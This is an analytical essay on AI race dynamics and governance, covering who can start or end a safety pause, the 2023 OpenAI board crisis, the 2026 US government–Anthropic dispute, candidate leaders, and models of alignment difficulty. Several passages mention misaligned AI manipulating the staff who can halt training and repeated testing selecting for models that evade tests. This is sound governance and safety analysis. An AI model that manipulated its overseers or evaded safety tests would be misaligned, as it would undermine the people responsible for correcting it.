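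### Three ways to explain what a government does

The political scientist Graham Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that a government is really a conglomerate of large organisations and political actors. His 1971 book *Essence of Decision* developed the idea through the crisis of October 1962, when the US discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade. Allison explained the blockade in three ways:

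- **A rational choice.** The blockade put pressure on the Soviet Union without starting a war, and left the next move to Moscow.
- **The output of organisations following routines.** The Navy had ships nearby and a plan for a blockade. The Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile, and its existing plan involved far more bombing than President Kennedy wanted.
- **The result of bargaining among officials.** Most of Kennedy's advisers at first preferred air strikes. Some of the people closest to him argued for a blockade and prevailed.

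Political scientists have criticised these models heavily. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined their internal logic and concluded that all three need substantial reformulation. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that the 1999 revised edition of Allison's book neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of its original conceptual problems. The models are therefore more useful for raising questions about a leader than for predicting what it will do.

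In all the racing models described earlier, a developer chooses rationally and pauses when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. An analyst who looks at routines would ask whether the order to pause reaches the people and machines that must carry it out. Before the US government set up a system for urgent intelligence in 1959, a critical warning took nine and a half hours to reach the White House, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. Within a year, the new system had cut this to less than an hour. OpenAI had a similar problem in September 2026, when its automatic shutdown failed and a run continued for hours after the alarm.

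An analyst studying bargaining would ask who wants the pause, who doesn't, and what each can do about it. Even a singleton, which by definition has a single decision-making agency at the top, could contain people who disagree about what that agency should do.

### Who can order a pause and who can undo it

For a large AI company, the answer involves at least eight groups:

| Part of the leader | How it could start a pause | How it could end or weaken one |
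|---|---|---|
| Executives | Order research to stop | Order it to resume, or define the pause narrowly |
| Board | Instruct the chief executive, or appoint a new one | Do the same in the other direction |
| Investors | Press the board for caution | Withhold money, or press for new directors |
| Research teams | Report a danger, or refuse to continue | Resign and do the same work elsewhere |
| Cloud suppliers | Withhold computing power | Offer computing power to people who leave |
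| Security agencies | Ask for sensitive work to stop | Insist that work they need continues |
| Elected officials | Pass a law or issue an order | Repeal it, or demand faster progress |
| Courts | Block a project | Strike down the order that stopped it |

Starting a pause takes one successful decision, but keeping it going for three months requires that nobody with the power to end it does so. A single chain of command makes a pause easier to start, but it makes the pause easier to sustain only if few people can reverse the order.

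Hastings-Woodhouse proposes rules that would make a government AI project easy to stop and hard to restart. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the AI so that it could not manipulate that person. Whoever called the halt might have to justify it within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. The President could also order an immediate halt. But if lower levels could not resolve the problem, only a board of technical experts could decide whether to resume or extend the pause. The project would also need a supermajority of the board to begin training a model, start using it internally or give it wider access to computers and data.

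This reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most worried member of staff, rather than the most optimistic developer, decides for everyone. The drawbacks are false alarms and perhaps sabotage by someone who only pretends to be worried, so she wants senior approval for pauses longer than about an hour. The plan also depends on the board's independence. If a President who wanted to resume could replace its members, the supermajority would offer little protection.

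### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had clear formal authority because it governed the non-profit that controlled the business, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. Four of the six directors made the decision, including Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Helen Toner, whose argument about nonproliferation appeared earlier.

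Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, offered to hire him and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and Sutskever signed it too. Many employees also stood to lose money, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned on 21 November with a mostly new board. Toner, Sutskever and a third director who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

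A law firm's review, finished in March 2024, found that Altman's dismissal was caused by a breakdown in trust, not by concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis is therefore not an example of a company overruling a safety pause. But the people who reversed the dismissal could have reversed a pause in the same way, since the board could not stop the staff from leaving and depended on Microsoft for chips.

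The aftermath also affected safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on superintelligence alignment. Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Because other developers existed, both could continue their work, Leike at Anthropic and Sutskever at Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded.

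### Two laboratories in one company

Google owned two leading AI laboratories for nine years. It had started Google Brain, and it bought the London company DeepMind in 2014. The laboratories competed for researchers and credit, and DeepMind spent years negotiating unsuccessfully for more independence.

In spring 2022, DeepMind and the Google research division that included Brain published large language models about a week apart. In its Chinchilla paper, DeepMind found that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and recommended roughly 20 units of text for each of a model's weights. The Google division's model, PaLM, had 540 billion weights and about 1.4 units of text for each. DeepMind's results suggested that Google's other laboratory had used one of the company's largest training runs on a wasteful design.

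The case supports both sides. A company that acted as one would have shared the finding before paying for the training run. But DeepMind might never have produced the finding if everyone at Google had worked on the same model. Google merged the laboratories in April 2023, five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. If pressure from a strong competitor united them, a leader with no competitor might find it harder to keep its teams working together.

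### The US government and Anthropic

A state is even less unified, as the US government's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 illustrate. The company refused to let its AI be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In late February President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a risk to the military supply chain.

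The Air Force told contractors in mid-July to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, then told them within a month to disregard the instruction for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). With permission, the NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos model, which its officials considered important for finding weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. A former official said that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament".

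In August a federal judge struck down one of Hegseth's two designations and blocked the government-wide ban. In September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Between the two rulings, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic," and the next day Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, announced that the company was still a designated risk (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

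The Pentagon did eventually stop using Anthropic's AI. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had used Claude to analyse intelligence and had to move to other models. According to 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because several systems relied on Claude. Even with a clear order and its own staff, the country's largest department needed more than half a year to stop using one supplier's software.

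The government was also divided over policy. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles favour some oversight, while Michael and David Sacks worry that regulation or a slowdown would harm development and competition. A new task force has 120 days to reconcile the factions. One of its leaders, Scott Kupor, said there was "no daylight" between the President and anyone else on the need to win. If the factions agree only on winning, the government could coordinate a race more easily than a pause.

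Six weeks later, the White House ordered the Commerce Department to close a loophole that allegedly let companies in China use advanced American chips remotely. Within hours, Trump told reporters that he understood both sides and had not yet decided (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*). Bessent wanted tougher controls and had publicly criticised Lutnick's department. Export controls are among the main ways a leading American developer could protect its lead, so such a delay could directly reduce the time it has for safety work.

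These disputes concerned military contracts, regulation and chips, and the government might unite faster in an emergency. But they show that judges can resist a President's order, the President himself can soften it, and agencies can have a reason to carry on as before. A state that took over a leading AI company would bring these problems into the project.

### What disappears with independent developers

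If the leading developer is internally divided, some of its staff may at least notice its mistakes. But they depend on it for their jobs, information and computing power, so they cannot fully replace independent developers.

Nobody yet knows which approach to alignment will work. If three approaches each have an independent 30 percent chance of working, pursuing all three gives a 66 percent chance that at least one succeeds. A single project could also pursue all three, and Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that it give each approach a separate team. But one management would control all the budgets, and if it lost faith in an approach, the researchers could not continue their work elsewhere, whereas Leike and Sutskever could in 2024.

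Independent developers also criticise each other's systems. In summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. Each company had its own tests and enough experience to interpret what it found. Employees of a single leader have as strong a motive to overlook its faults as competitors have to exaggerate each other's.

Hastings-Woodhouse tries to recreate some of this criticism inside a government project. She wants internal auditors, a team that estimates risk but has no part in managing it, and a formal channel for dissent. Her example of such a channel comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical objections. In her version, a representative could present the objection to keep the employee anonymous, and the panel would have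 to resolve the dispute instead of merely recording it. These measures would help with faults that somebody in the project had noticed, but less with faults that everyone missed because they had all learned to look in the same places.

### One reviewer or two

The value of a second opinion is easy to calculate. Suppose a quarter of the models a developer submits for safety review are dangerous. A reviewer passes 20 percent of the dangerous models and blocks 10 percent of the safe ones.

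| Review | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models wrongly blocked | Chance that an approved model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% | 6.9% |
| Two independent reviewers, either can block | 4% | 19% | 1.6% |
| Two reviewers with half their misses in common, either can block | 11% | 19% | 4.4% |
| Two independent reviewers, one approval is enough | 36% | 1% | 10.8% |

Two independent reviewers reduce the danger by about three quarters but raise nearly twice as many false alarms. If half of each reviewer's misses come from faults that neither could have seen, adding the second reviewer helps much less. Reviewers at the same company, with the same tests and training, probably share more blind spots than reviewers at different companies, though the shared research methods described earlier limit the difference.

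The last row shows that adding a second reviewer makes the process less safe if managers can follow whichever reviewer approves. Competing developers have a similar weakness today, because none of them can block another's model. A competitor's review helps only if the competitor gets access to the model and somebody with authority acts on what it finds.

### When internal conflict is easier to settle

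A supporter of a single leader can accept that organisations split internally and still point out that states are much harder to manage. A chief executive can dismiss a manager who ignores a pause, and a court can enforce a contract between a company and its cloud supplier, but no authority has that kind of power over China and the United States. Inspecting your own data centre is also far easier than inspecting a rival's.

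This advantage is real, but it makes AI safer only if several things are true:

- **Somebody has the final say, and the others accept it.** OpenAI's board had the final say in law but not in practice.
- **The losing side cannot leave and carry on.** A research team that can take its knowledge to another company with enough chips has a strong bargaining position. With a truly dominant leader this threat weakens, because there is no comparable place to go.
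- **The dispute ends well before the lead does.** The legal fight over Anthropic's designation had lasted six months by the September ruling, as long as the hypothetical company's whole lead.
- **The settlement favours caution when caution is right.** OpenAI settled its crisis in five days, much faster than any treaty, but the side with the chips and the staff won.

The second condition creates a conflict for the single-leader argument. Removing the alternatives makes it easier for managers to enforce a pause, but also to enforce a decision to go ahead against the advice of their own safety researchers.

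### A pause that four parties can end

Suppose the hypothetical company's chief executive orders the three-month pause, and the chief executive, the board, the largest investors and the government can each end it. At the end of the first month, and again at the end of the second, each has a 10 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The pause has only a 43 percent chance of lasting three months. If the company moves its research compute to safety during the pause, the possibility of an early end raises the average risk of catastrophe in Gan's model from 55 percent to 61 percent, almost as much as certainly losing one of the three months would.

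The company could require both the chief executive and the board to agree before research resumed, which would raise the chance of a full pause to 64 percent and lower the risk to about 59 percent. But it cannot impose such a rule on its investors or its government. The rule would also do nothing if one event, such as a surprise release by the foreign competitor, persuaded all four parties at once to resume research.

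Before the handoff, the company also has to decide whether its AI is trustworthy enough to take over. The two domestic competitors employ many of the outsiders best able to check that judgement. If the government merged the three companies, it would end their race, but those outsiders would become colleagues of the people whose work they were checking. The merged company could preserve some of their independence by letting them keep their own tests and managers and giving them the power to block the handoff.

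## Asking who the leader would be

The hypothetical company plans to use three months of its lead to pause. Another leader might not pause at all, and its lead would add no safety. With the usual safety effort, the risk of catastrophe in Gan's model is 66 percent for a leader that pauses for three months and 75 percent for one that does not. If the two kinds of leader are equally likely, the expected risk is about 70 percent, which halves the expected benefit of the lead. The claim that a single leader is safer is therefore incomplete until its supporters say who would lead.

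The debate has four main candidates:

| Test | Private company | US government project | Chinese state-backed project | Multilateral project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to spend the lead on safety | Some pauses of a few weeks, despite investors | Doubtful if its purpose is to beat China | Little public evidence | Part of the purpose, at least on paper |
| Ability to secure its work | Probably too weak against a hostile state | Strong, but a prime target | State protection, and also a prime target | Strong, but with more governments and sites to guard |
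| Power to restrain others | Very little without its government | Law at home, trade and military power abroad | Law at home, less control of chips abroad | Members' laws and most of the chip supply chain |
| Accountability | Board, owners and its own government | Elections, courts and Congress, if they know about it | Mainly the Communist Party's leaders | Member governments can check one another |
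| Rivals' likely reaction | Competitors hurry, and its government may take over | China hurries, steals or sabotages | The US hurries, steals or sabotages | Fewer outsiders, but China may still race |

### A private company

Private companies hold the lead today, and some have paused for weeks. Their record on security is worse. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) states that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner also writes that the companies need government help to keep such spies out.

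A company that built AGI would also have to decide whom the system obeys. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) expects it to obey either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. An AGI that obeyed the chief executive could make that person a dictator. One that obeyed the governing bodies would give power to the largest shareholders, unless the chief executive outwitted or ignored the board.

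Forethought thinks a company is the candidate least likely to rule the world. The company's government starts with far more power, can monitor the company and can take it over by force. But a company that weak also couldn't restrain foreign developers. Forethought also expects the government to step in if a company gets close to AGI, probably in haste and without involving other countries. People who back a company as leader may therefore get a badly prepared government project instead.

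*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* suggests leaving development to companies that operate under government rules and are open to investors from around the world. It argues that this would be more practical than a large international project, especially if AGI is close. Foreign investors would share the profits, but owning shares would not by itself let them stop a training run.

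### A US government project

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the US government would have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought cloud companies and AI laboratories might form a joint venture with the government, which would work with them much as it works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He did not expect this to look like literal nationalisation, but he did expect a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site.

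His argument is about control as well as security. He expects superintelligence to be the most powerful military weapon, and he does not want a chief executive to command it. He argues that courts, laws and generals' refusal to follow illegal orders have long kept the US armed forces in check, whereas AI companies' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. He also imagines a decision much like the hypothetical company's, in which safety tests are ambiguous and the project is considering a three-month delay when intelligence reports show that China has stolen the weights. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government would handle this well, but he trusts start-ups less.

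These reasons suggest that a government could protect and enforce a pause, but it might not want one. Forethought warned in 2024 that if the US centralised development to beat China, slowing down could become politically harder at the crucial time, even with a longer lead. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing in general could make rivals speed up, and a national project could have this effect on China.

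Hastings-Woodhouse would give the project a geopolitics division to track adversaries and prepare for crises such as the theft of model weights, a foreign AGI or an attempt by insiders to seize power. Such plans would reduce panic but do little to restrain a President determined to win.

No such project has appeared so far. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found that as of May 2026 the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars and democracies had not formed a coalition. He calls this verdict provisional because some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 or later. In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", but Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a task force for outreach to AI companies, infrastructure operators, and consumer and religious groups, not a project to build AI.

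### A Chinese state-backed project

There is little evidence about how careful a Chinese developer would be if it led. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* observes that most research on misaligned AI has come from the West, though some safety work is emerging in China. A Chinese project might therefore be less prepared to use a pause well, but it could learn from published Western research. Aschenbrenner worried that China might race ahead with less caution than the US. He also allowed that the Communist Party might see AI as a threat to itself and regulate it heavily, and that fear would give it a strong motive to stop.

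Accountability is a more serious problem. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two researchers' estimates of the chance that fewer than 20 people end up controlling almost all the world's resources, assuming that AI itself does not take over. Both put it at about 50 percent if China becomes dominant. If the US does, one puts it at 10 to 20 percent, depending on the year. The other puts it at 22 percent if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, and 7 percent if that happens by 2045.

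The researchers present these numbers as part of a rough calculation and say they could easily get a different overall result on another day. Even so, the difference between the countries is large enough to matter. But the US figure is not reassuring, especially if the companies' employees are right that automated research is close.

A leading Chinese developer would also find it harder to restrain developers abroad than a US one would, because the US and its allies control much of the supply of advanced chips. With China ahead, the US would have the reasons for theft, sabotage and haste that Americans now attribute to China.

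### A multilateral project

Forethought's proposals start from the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a world government by default. The project's board decides what goals and rules to give its AGI. If the AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other powers and stop anyone else from building a similar system. It could still choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to. Forethought does not know how likely this is, but thinks nobody can rule it out.

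With that possibility in mind, Forethought wants governments to lead the project, because democracies, unlike companies, have experience of controlling political power. It wants several governments to share control so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. It would restrict control to democracies, partly because the US would never give the whole world an equal say. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good form of government, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project. Forethought wants the arrangement to be temporary, because people will be better able to design a permanent one after more thought and with AGI's help.

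Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, turns these ideas into a draft treaty. His model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which also began under an interim agreement.

| Part of the plan | Proposal | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | The US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | To combine countries that already share intelligence with key chip suppliers |
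| Monopoly | Members stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project | To leave time for pauses |
| Votes | The US has 52 percent, but major decisions need two thirds of votes and two thirds of founders | To attract the US without letting it decide everything |
| Data centres | Half are in the US, and the leaders of every founding country have access to kill switches | To stop the US from seizing the project |
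| Weights | Each founder holds an encrypted part, and two thirds must agree to unlock them | To prevent the same thing |
| Outsiders | Countries that stop frontier training get cheap access, some equity and a promise that members will not use AI against their sovereignty | To reduce theft, racing and attacks |
| Time limit | A permanent arrangement follows within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner | To avoid locking in early mistakes |

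With 52 percent of the votes, the US could settle routine matters alone and block any major decision. To pass a major decision, it would need the support of at least five of the eight other founders. MacAskill's examples of major decisions include what to align the AGI to and whether to deploy it, but not whether to resume training after a pause. If resuming training counts as routine, the US alone could vote to end a pause, and the other founders would have to use a kill switch to keep training stopped.

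MacAskill also wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that the project is decisively ahead. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the ability to stop and start would be worth it. If the treaty failed to provide that ability, the project would have brought the danger closer without gaining time to deal with it.

MacAskill prefers this plan only tentatively. He worries that bureaucracy could cause bad decisions or let competitors catch up, and that involving more countries would make secrets harder to protect. The plan would also concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. In 2024, Forethought considered a single western project probably harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power. The treaty's safeguards address this concern only if the US cannot easily set them aside.

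### The case against secret development

A leader of any kind might try to hide how far ahead it is. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that the first project to reach AGI will keep it secret for months while using it to build stronger systems. Its managers will fear a public backlash and will not want to alert competitors. A few dozen people will then judge whether the AI is aligned, and a similarly small group will decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks they will most likely end up with a misaligned AI that they believe is aligned. Even if the AI is aligned, they will have unprecedented power.

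Bringing in the government might make matters worse. Kokotajlo argues that even managers with bad intentions would want to tell the President their secret, because a President who already knows it is likely to see a whistleblower as a traitor. Secrecy may not even work against the intended rival. The Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project while it was still being kept secret from Congress.

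Kokotajlo once thought that openness would cause a race, which the least careful developer might win. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that even good people will be tempted to abuse their power. He wants developers to report what their best internal systems can do, publish their reasons for thinking those systems safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to those systems. He does not want developers to publish their weights.

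That access might help a rival copy the hypothetical company's model. Suppose the company lost one of its three months of pause as a result. In Gan's model, the company would still break even provided the outsiders made safety research one and a half times as productive during the other two months. Ten thousand extra people might achieve that, but they would have only those two months to learn how the system works and find something useful.

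### Why a careful leader may not stay careful

People behave well partly because they depend on others with similar power, who can object, refuse to cooperate or retaliate. A dominant developer would feel much less of this pressure, and its position would attract people who wanted power. Kokotajlo describes how its leaders' behavior might begin to change. If they had made reckless decisions, they might fear a trial if they gave up control, and ask their AI how to avoid one.

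Even if the leader stayed kind, everyone else would live at its mercy. Some people consider this wrong in itself, just as slavery is wrong even under a kind master. A coalition with real consent from its citizens would have a better claim to rule, but a fast takeoff would leave little time to obtain that consent. Two or three separate projects could restrain one another if they did not collude. The objection is also weaker against a leader only months ahead, because its rivals can still catch up.

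### Trusting one's own side

People who say that somebody must win usually mean their own side. *China Derangement Syndrome* collects statements by Sam Altman, the investor Marc Andreessen and others in favour of an American-led victory. Anthropic also wants democracies to lead and, as a leading American company, would benefit if they did. MacAskill's plan would make Britain, where Forethought is based, a founding member.

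Suppose an American and a Chinese observer both accept Gan's model. Each thinks a leader from their own country has an 80 percent chance of pausing for three months, and a leader from the other country has a 20 percent chance. Each therefore puts the risk at about 68 percent if their own country leads and 73 percent if the other does. They agree about the value of a pause but reach opposite conclusions about who should lead.

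People with a stake in who leads can still be right, and outsiders can check some of their reasons more easily than others. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a system that can correct its mistakes. Outsiders can examine whether courts, a legislature and critics are able to correct a project, and these might not be able to correct a secret American one.

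### Whether racing selects for risk-takers

Even a fair judge cannot choose the leader if developers win the position by racing. Cutting safety work saves time, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, so the developer in front is more likely than the average one to have cut it. Anyone arguing for a single leader therefore cannot assume that the leader will be careful, or even as careful as the average developer.

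In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, the race winners chose Unsafe more often than the losers. The rules guaranteed this, because each Unsafe choice moved a player half a step further than a Safe one. The result illustrates the selection problem but doesn't measure its size among real developers.

The size of the effect depends on what else makes developers fast. Suppose that speed is the sum of ability and risk-taking, that the two vary independently on normal distributions, and that the fastest of N developers wins. The winner's average risk-taking, in standard deviations above the mean, is

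m × r / √(a² + r²).

Here r and a measure how much speed varies because of risk-taking and ability, and m is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for four developers). The table converts the result into the share of developers who take less risk than a winner at that average level:

| Developers | Risk-taking and ability vary equally | Ability varies three times as much |
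|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 57% |
| 4 | 77% | 63% |
| 10 | 86% | 69% |

Supporters of a single leader can reply that security, talent or state backing may decide the race, which would make the right-hand column more realistic. Present differences in compute support them, because these affect a laboratory's speed much more than safety spending does. Gan's usual safety effort takes 5 percent of a laboratory's compute, and moving all of it to research would speed up that research by about 5 percent. Parrack's estimated 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes a laboratory 1.9 times as fast. Careful companies may also attract good researchers, as Anthropic attracted Jan Leike, and accidents can slow careless ones, as when OpenAI abandoned a training run in September.

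But this reply is much weaker when safety requires a pause of several months, because a careless rival close behind would then take the lead. Competition is therefore likely to favor reckless developers most strongly when a careful leader would be most valuable.

Developers can also gamble on speed itself, for example by relying entirely on an untried method. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, found that winner-take-all contests do not always favour gamblers. In one of their examples, a steady player always scores 1, while a gambler scores 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise, so both average 1. The gambler wins a third of the time whether it faces one steady opponent or three. That is less than an even share against one opponent (a half) but more than an even share against three (a quarter).

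Reducing the number of developers from four to two could therefore remove the advantage of this kind of gamble, but not the advantage of a shortcut that reliably saves time. In Dekel and Scotchmer's model, a choice that improves a player's whole range of results has an advantage however many players there are.

### Choosing a leader for the merged company

If selection made a careless leader twice as likely as a careful one, instead of equally likely, the expected risk in the worked example would rise from 70 to 72 percent. Who leads matters more when a careful leader can do more with its lead. If a careful leader also moved its research compute to safety, the same change in odds would raise the expected risk from 65 to 68 percent.

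A government that merged the hypothetical company with its two domestic competitors could improve these odds by putting the most careful of the three teams in charge, instead of leaving the choice to a race. But if it had arranged the merger to beat the foreign competitor, it would probably choose the fastest team.

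## Varying alignment difficulty and takeoff speed

Even with the most careful team in charge, the hypothetical company's pause makes AI safer only if three months of work makes a difference. That depends on how hard alignment is and how fast AI is improving when the company stops.

### When a longer lead helps most

Suppose alignment takes some number of months of safety work, and nobody knows the number in advance. An illustrative model gives this number a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the median is M months and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true number is between 0.37M and 2.7M. A developer that spends t months on safety succeeds with probability

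Φ(ln(t/M)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Spending six months instead of three then has these effects:

| Median need | Success with 3 months | Success with 6 months | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 86% | 96% | 10 points |
| 6 months | 24% | 50% | 26 points |
| 24 months | 2% | 8% | 6 points |
| 60 months | 0.1% | 1% | 1 point |

The gain is largest, at 27 points, when the median is 4.2 months. Extra time matters most when alignment takes about as long as the leader has, because three months is usually enough if alignment takes much less time, and six months is almost never enough if it takes five years.

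People who are less sure how hard alignment is should see smaller differences between these cases. With a log standard deviation of 2, the gains for medians of 1, 6 and 60 months are 11, 14 and 6 points.

The model counts an unfinished solution as a failure. In Gan's model, by contrast, every month of work removes part of the danger, so a short pause still helps when alignment is hard. Nobody knows whether unfinished alignment work would protect anyone from a superintelligence.

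### Catching mistakes and trying again

Some of Anthropic's researchers think alignment is in the middle of this range. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay about AI at roughly the level of human experts, calls alignment "tractable but not trivial". It argues that ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned system, but that the developer could probably detect the problem before it caused irreversible harm. The developer would check each model with about half a dozen largely independent methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. After a warning sign, the developer would look for the cause, rewind training as far as necessary and try again.

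A lead pays for more attempts. Suppose each attempt takes a month, an aligned model always passes the tests, and a misaligned one slips through 5 percent of the time. The developer stops at the first model that passes:

| Chance that an attempt produces an aligned model | Attempts | Ends with an aligned model | Ends with a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 63% | 7% |
| 30% | 6 | 82% | 10% |
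| 3% | 3 | 8% | 13% |
| 3% | 6 | 15% | 24% |

In the remaining cases, no model passes, and the developer at least knows that it has failed. When alignment is hard, doubling the number of attempts adds more false successes than real ones, so a longer lead makes the developer more likely to trust a dangerous model.

The real figures could be worse, because repeated attempts tend to select for models that evade the tests. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the tests could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times, but with only two or three tests, a handful of attempts might be too many. The essay also predicts that the approach will start to fail once AI is much better than humans at reasoning about safety.

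Its optimism comes mainly from experience with earlier models, whose faults thorough testing could have caught. OpenAI's later model for long tasks weakens that evidence because it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer still described alignment as uncertain. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave this uncertainty as the reason not to let AI build better AI, known as recursive self-improvement, without human oversight.

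The essay acknowledges that alignment might be very slow and expensive even at this level. Its plan would then work only if competition and regulation left developers enough time. A lead of a few months could provide some of that time, but so could a rule that slowed every developer.

### If only a long halt is enough

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that the only acceptable course is to stop developing superintelligence worldwide until people can build it safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long held that alignment is very difficult. They think even a five-year pause might be too short and want an agreement that could last for decades.

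They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both paused but let others continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. If the median time needed for safety work is five years, the lognormal model puts the chance of success at 18 percent after two years of work and 76 percent after ten. A 90 percent chance would require an 18-year pause.

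Supporters of a single leader can reply that AI will do the work much faster. Scher and colleagues accept that relying on AI for this might succeed but consider it an irresponsible gamble. Early AGI might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger AI would be more dangerous to build. Developers might not be able to trust either enough to use it.

A dominant leader could also try to impose the halt itself. It would have to stop its rivals before they caught up, but it could then spend decades on alignment. The argument could then hold even if alignment is hard, but only under demanding conditions. Scher and colleagues propose tracking the world's AI chips, banning groups of more than 16 leading chips outside monitored sites, and restricting the research of perhaps tens of thousands of people. No company could enforce this. The US government could do much of it at home, but it would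 need China's agreement or some way to force China to comply.

If the power to compel China came from the leader's new AI, the leader would need to control a system strong enough to overcome a nuclear state. That system might be one that nobody knows how to align. The leader's plan would then work only if AI became strong enough to enforce a halt before it became too dangerous to control. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before anyone trains AI that dangerous, because afterwards governments would have to control its use as well as further training.

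The leader would also have to stop its own development, after winning the power to continue unopposed. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of becoming dominant with an AI it can control, a 50 percent chance of then stopping everyone, itself included, for ten years, and a 76 percent chance of solving alignment in that time. Its overall chance of solving alignment this way is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.76, or about 11 percent, compared with 1 percent after six months of safety work. But the other 89 percent would include failed attempts at dominance that could lead to war, and cases where the leader became dominant and did not stop.

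Dominance therefore strengthens the argument most when the leader already has the power to enforce a halt. A coalition that included both the US and China might have that power, but a company with a six-month lead does not.

### How the safety tax changes with capability

Alignment may be easy at one level of capability and hard at another. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) represents this as a curve. The horizontal axis is capability, which can be measured by how much work developers have put into it. The vertical axis is the safety tax, here the safety work needed as a share of capability work.

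Some problems have a nearly permanent solution. Once builders have fire-resistant materials, they can keep using them at little extra expense, so the tax falls. Computer security requires continual work because new systems bring new weaknesses. Many technologies combine the two patterns, with a difficult period followed by a smaller permanent tax.

Cotton-Barratt expects the curve to peak somewhere in the middle. Weak versions of a technology need little protection, and once the technology is mature, developers have nothing important left to learn about making it safe. In between, they have to put resources into both safety research and safeguards.

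The height of the peak probably matters most. Suppose crossing it takes six months of capability work. A 50 percent tax would add three months of safety work for the same staff, which fits within the hypothetical company's lead. At the other extreme, Cotton-Barratt considers a tax of 1,000 times the capability work, which would add 500 years.

A sudden jump in capability could require nearly all further work to go to safety for a while, and a developer without a lead would fall behind if it did this. The length of this period also matters, because a leader might accept one short interruption but not a series of them.

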